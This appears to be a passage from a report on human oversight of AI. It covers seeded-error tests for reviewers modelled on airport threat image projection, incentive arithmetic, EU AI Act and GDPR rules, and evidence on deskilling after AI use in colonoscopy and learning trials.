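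In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on projected threats reflect how well they find real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation higher a screener's projection score was, their odds of finding the real item were nearly 1.5 times as high.

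Projection scores were better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would catch. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones, so a projection score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Comparing screeners also required many projected threats. With about 100 per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a minimum of 80% for decisions such as compulsory retraining, which required an average of 214 projected threats per screener.

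In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether projection could also make screeners better at their job, using students who searched for one letter among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%. But the planted targets had to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and planting only one of these letters did not help them find the other.

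These students met planted targets far more often than screeners do. In the experiment with the 74.4% result, a quarter of all trials contained one. Becker and colleagues also cite research that found higher detection at airports that had adopted projection than at others, although these airports may differ in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding known cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. Using two readers is a demanding comparison, and the result doesn't show whether known cases would help someone who reads alone.

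### How large a penalty makes checking worthwhile

Rare errors also weaken the incentive to check, as the earlier examples of paying for accuracy showed. The incentive is weaker still when an office audits only some of the work. Suppose skipping a check saves a reviewer effort *e*. The AI errs with probability *ε*, the office audits the outcome with probability *q*, and a missed error that comes to light costs her *F*. By skipping, she saves *e* and faces an expected loss of *q* × *ε* × *F*. Care pays only if:

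*q* × *ε* × *F* ≥ *e*

If a check takes one minute and the office audits 10% of cases, *F* must be worth at least 200 minutes of her effort when the AI errs in 5% of cases, and at least 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) when it errs in 1%.

The office can change this by placing known mistakes, or seeded errors, among the real cases, as Yin and colleagues proposed. It doesn't need an audit to learn that she missed one of these. If seeded errors make up a share *s* of her cases, care pays when:

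(*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *ε*) × *F* ≥ *e*

The table gives the smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile, in minutes of effort.

| AI's error rate | 10% audited, no seeded errors | All cases audited, no seeded errors | 10% audited, 2% seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| **1%** | 1,000 | 100 | 48 |
| **0.1%** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

If the office seeds errors into 2% of cases, the penalty never needs to exceed about 50, however accurate the AI becomes, because the office controls how often the reviewer meets an error. Without seeding, when the AI errs in 1% of cases, even auditing every case would only reduce the required penalty to 100.

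This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer weighs only her effort against an expected penalty and knows all these figures. It also assumes that a check catches every error, that skipping one catches none, and that auditors recognise every mistake they meet. If her checks catch only 80% of errors, the figure of 48 rises to about 60. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that she can't tell seeded errors from real ones. If she can spot the seeded errors at a glance, she can skip everything else, and the figure returns to 1,000.

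The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who is penalized only for missed errors can protect herself by reporting every doubtful case, so the office has to count unnecessary reports as well. *F* could be a retraining session or an awkward conversation with a manager instead of a fine.

### How to run a seeded-error test

The best source of seeded errors is the AI's own past mistakes, which an office can take from its earlier audits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, planted errors of the kind found in financial summaries, such as a figure from an old quarter, another company's figure or two swapped digits. The seeded errors should cover every type that matters, since practice with one type may not help with another. They should include omissions, because the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

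Seeded errors also have to look natural. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one in six projected threats looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. They estimate that without them, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%. Artificial-looking threats were much rarer in packed bags than among loose items, so an office should plant its errors in cases of ordinary complexity.

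It should also stop using errors that nearly everyone catches. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years and became less useful for comparing screeners, perhaps partly because the screeners had learned to recognise the stored images.

Seeding errors in 2% of cases changes reviewers' incentive, but it may do little about the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, seeding raises the share of cases with an error to about 3%, still very low. An office that wants to change how readily people report errors could add short practice sessions in which half the cases contain errors, and watch whether false alarms rise.

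Even if the only aim is measurement, seeding errors in 2% of cases produces results slowly. A clerk who reviews 50 cases a day sees one seeded error a day and needs about five months to see 100. If she has caught 15 of her first 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Early results can show that a whole team misses a certain type of error, but they are a poor basis for disciplining an individual reviewer.

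**What to tell reviewers.** Like the airport's screeners, staff should know that the office seeds errors but not where. After each seeded case, the software should show the reviewer the error and whether she caught it. Planted targets also helped the students who received no feedback, but Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because without it people never learn about the targets they missed.

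The mix of feedback also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images on a commercial platform, where a third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. When the share of cancerous cells among these known images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms, although the other images had not changed. An office should therefore avoid sending a message such as "Correct, no error" after every clean case, since reviewers would learn from these messages to expect no errors.

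To keep seeded errors from being released, the software should save the AI's original output, show the altered copy only to the reviewer, and block that copy whatever she decides. She then has to review the original, because she may have stopped looking once she found the seeded error. Airport screeners likewise examine a bag again after the projected image of a weapon is removed. If a reviewer might act on a case before the software steps in, for instance by phoning the customer, the office can use closed cases instead. The office should also log every seeded error, confirm that none has been released, and exclude them from its estimates of the AI's error rate.

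Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system notifies them that it planted nothing. When a reviewer reports an error that turns out not to be a test, someone must investigate it.

The main measures are the share of seeded errors that each reviewer catches and the share of known correct cases that she wrongly reports. Suppose Ana catches 60 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly reports 5 of 100 correct cases, while Ben catches 80 and wrongly reports 30. Ben looks better if the office counts only caught errors, but Ana separates right from wrong more clearly. In the bell-curve model, the averages for right and wrong cases are 1.9 standard deviations apart for Ana and 1.4 for Ben. She may need only encouragement to report her doubts sooner, while he needs to learn what the errors look like.

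It also helps to record the type of error, how many cases the reviewer had already handled that day and what she opened before deciding. *Counting the Bandages* similarly measured an AI reviewer's effort by counting the lines it looked up in the companies' accounts.

Reviewers can also give the probability that a case contains an error, rather than a yes or no. Epping and colleagues first corrected each person's probabilities, then averaged nine people's judgements and used the known images to correct the average. This method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy ones. Nine reviewers per case is too many for most offices, but a smaller team could use the known cases to check whether its probabilities are too low.

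### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Some rules require a person to oversee an algorithm without requiring evidence that the person can catch its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also argued that the policies give a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using faulty or controversial algorithms and shifts the blame for errors to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports its oversight plan, then submit both to public review.

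*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that supports doubts about human oversight. Giving people a score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Others think better design can make human oversight work. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes treating overseers as fallible and surrounding them with safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) says an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that people may be included for reasons other than catching errors,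 such as treating those affected with dignity or taking responsibility for the result.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present. A seeded-error test could provide some of the evidence he wants, and the results from developers and physicians suggest that many arrangements would fail it. But an agency could also pass the test with a system that should not exist. For example, a caseworker might catch every wrong figure in a benefit-fraud score without being able to question whether the agency should score claimants at all.

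### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

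These rules do not apply yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, after a 2026 amendment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when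 deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The Court gave no figure for how strong the influence must be, but it noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender's record of how often its staff depart from a score would therefore be relevant evidence. Tests with seeded errors could also show whether staff depart from the score when it is wrong, although the Court did not discuss such tests.

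## Changing the division of work as skills and models change

A claims clerk who now catches most of the errors planted to test her may miss more of them after a year in which the AI does nearly all the work. By then, her employer may also have replaced the model, and customers may be sending in different kinds of claims. A division of work that was right when the office adopted it can become wrong after any of these changes.

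Habits can also change quickly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that AI use for regular work rose from 19.0% in the first to 65.2% in the third. The paper presents this as a sign of deskilling, but these figures measure how much people used AI, not what they could still do without it.

### Doctors who work without AI after getting used to it

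The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the tool was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226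 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Around the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could explain the drop. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the centres had stopped doing screening ones, so the doctors may not have been busier overall.

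A stronger objection is that the patients may have changed. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them, so the researchers could only partly adjust for it. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain both drops, although doctors becoming less attentive could also explain them.

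Margondai and colleagues report another objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with secondary outcomes that did not fall significantly. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate, though this estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

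Two other studies found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates in the table are not directly comparable.

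| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, 19 experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, 6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, 7 less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would fit Osmani's suggestion that the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than lost their skill.

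Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half its examination rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without it. Over three years, their adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The study had no comparison hospital without AI, so it can't show how much they would have improved anyway.

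A randomised study could show how access to AI affects doctors' performance without it, but the largest one did not measure this. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at American veterans' hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those still waiting for it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of which examinations used the AI, so they could not tell how well doctors did without it.

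### Randomised trials with people who are still learning

There is better evidence that AI can keep people from building a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online solved fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The software removed the AI without warning for the last three problems.

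In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that test. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

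People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the whole difference. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes and pay did not depend on accuracy, so the drop may reflect less warm-up and less willingness to try rather than lasting harm.

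*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises longer and more realistic trials. In Bastani and colleagues (2025), school pupils who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse without it than pupils who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers learned less about an unfamiliar software library when they had access to AI, but Karny and colleagues (2024) detected no later loss of skill.

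*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was removed, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

None of these trials tested whether experienced workers lose skills, so an office has stronger grounds for limiting AI answers for trainees than for experienced staff.

### How a more accurate model can make joint results worse

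Staff who work with a model for months learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) had people label objects as defective or not with advice from an AI whose mistakes followed a simple rule, such as being wrong only about blue squares. Partway through, a more accurate version replaced it. People did better when the new version was wrong only about small blue squares. When it made mistakes on objects that the old version had handled correctly, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

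Suppose an office receives 800 typed and 200 handwritten claims a month. Its AI gets 8 typed claims and 80 handwritten ones wrong. The clerks have learned to trust it on typed claims and check the handwritten ones, and they correct three-quarters of the errors in those they check. A new model gets only 20 handwritten claims wrong, but it also gets 40 typed claims wrong, all in a foreign currency.

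| | Old model | New model, same checks | New model, clerks also check foreign-currency claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI errors** | 88 | 60 | 60 |
| **Errors that clerks correct** | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| **Errors that remain** | 28 | 45 | 15 |

The new model is more accurate, but until the clerks change what they check, the office makes 17 more mistakes a month.

Before it upgrades, the office can check for this problem by running both models on past claims with known outcomes and listing the claims that only the new model gets wrong. The list would show at once that foreign-currency claims need checking. With a language model, the new errors may not follow such a clear pattern, and staff may take longer to notice them.

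After an update, the office has to recheck any cut-offs based on the model's stated probabilities, since newer models are not always better calibrated. If the new model is better, so few cases may need a person that the old split wastes people's time.

### An allocation framework that counts fatigue and lost skill

A simple comparison of accuracy between a person and an AI system doesn't account for how assigning a task now affects the person who will do later work. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for software engineering and manufacturing that includes this effect.

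The framework scores each piece of work on five qualities, such as how repetitive or ambiguous it is. Fixed rules then exclude some arrangements, for instance by reserving safety supervision for people. A learning algorithm chooses among the remaining arrangements, which range from a person alone to the AI alone. Its reward is weighted 30% on quality, 20% on time, 10% on cost and 40% on the worker's well-being.

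After each piece of work, the framework updates its figures for the worker's fatigue, trust in the AI, and skill. Fatigue rises as she works and falls as she rests. Trust falls four times as fast after an error as it rises after a success. If the AI does more than 80% of the work for three cycles in a row, her skill starts to fall by 0.003 per cycle.

Pelechano and colleagues chose these numbers to be plausible and say they are not validated measurements. All the results come from simulations with no real workers. In eight simulated scenarios, having no rules worked best in four and strong rules in the other four.

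Removing skill loss from the model left every reported average unchanged over eight cycles, but this does not show that skill loss is harmless. At 0.003 per cycle, a worker's skill could fall by at most about 0.018 in that time. In the software scenario, people also still did 29% of the work on average, so the AI's share was usually too low for skill loss to begin.

An organisation can use the framework as a list of factors that an accuracy comparison omits, but it should not use the default numbers to divide work between people and AI. It would first have to measure how fast its own staff tire and how their unaided accuracy changes.

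### Which records to keep

Ordinary usage records are not enough to detect lost skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that they show what people do with AI but not whether they can do the task without it, and proposes linking them to independent tests. For each case, an office can record:

- the model's version and instructions, its answer and its stated probability
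- the kind of case, the person's decision and how long she took
- the correct outcome, if it later becomes known
- on a small sample of cases, the person's answer before she sees the AI's

The last item lets the office compare people alone with the AI alone at any time, without waiting for a formal trial.

### Which changes should trigger a new trial

Utah's prescribing pilot sets conditions for loosening review. An office also needs conditions for reconsidering its whole division of work between people and AI. The next table gives a first step for each kind of change and the support for that step.

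| Change | First step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **New model or new instructions** | Run old and new versions on the same past cases | The 2019 experiment shows that new errors can harm joint results, but it did not test this check |
| **Different mix of cases** | Work out accuracy separately for each kind of case | Arithmetic |
| **More errors in random audits** | Find out whether the AI or the reviewers got worse | Standard sampling statistics |
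| **Lower unaided accuracy** | Check whether the cases became harder, then retrain staff or reassign the work | Mixed evidence from colonoscopy |
| **Staff accept much more or much less of the AI's output** | Run a seeded-error test | A reasonable proposal |

A new three-arm trial is worth running when a change could alter who should decide a kind of case. Any change of model can do this, but a change in the mix of cases often can't. In the earlier example, the AI decided typed claims and clerks decided handwritten ones. If the share of handwritten claims rose from 20% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall from 93% to 90%, but the division would still be right because clerks would still be more accurate than the AI on handwritten claims (85% against 70%). The office should run the trial again if the clerks' accuracy on these claims drops towards 70%.

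### How much unaided practice to schedule

No study described here establishes how much practice people need. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, so if AI caused their decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

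An office can schedule enough unaided cases to notice a decline in its clerks' accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, it needs about 250 unaided cases before the fall and 250 after. Ten clerks who each decide one case a day without AI reach 250 in five weeks, but a single clerk would need about a year. To keep these cases from adding mistakes to finished work, the software can save the AI's answer to each one and send the case to a colleague if the clerk's answer differs.

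Whether practice is worth the time depends on how often the office will need the skill. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model without data, involving workers who are less accurate than the AI lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need when the AI fails. Suppose ten clerks each spend ten extra minutes a day on an unaided case, or about 420 hours a year in total. If the AI is unavailable for five days a year, the clerks have to decide 2,500 claims on their own. Keeping their accuracy at 85% instead of 75% would then prevent 250 errors, which works out to about 100 minutes of practice per error prevented. That much practice would be worthwhile if an error could make someone lose their home, but not for small claims that the office can correct later. This calculation holds only if one case a day preserves the skill completely. A large office could check this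 by giving a randomly chosen half of its clerks a daily unaided case and testing all the clerks without AI after six months.
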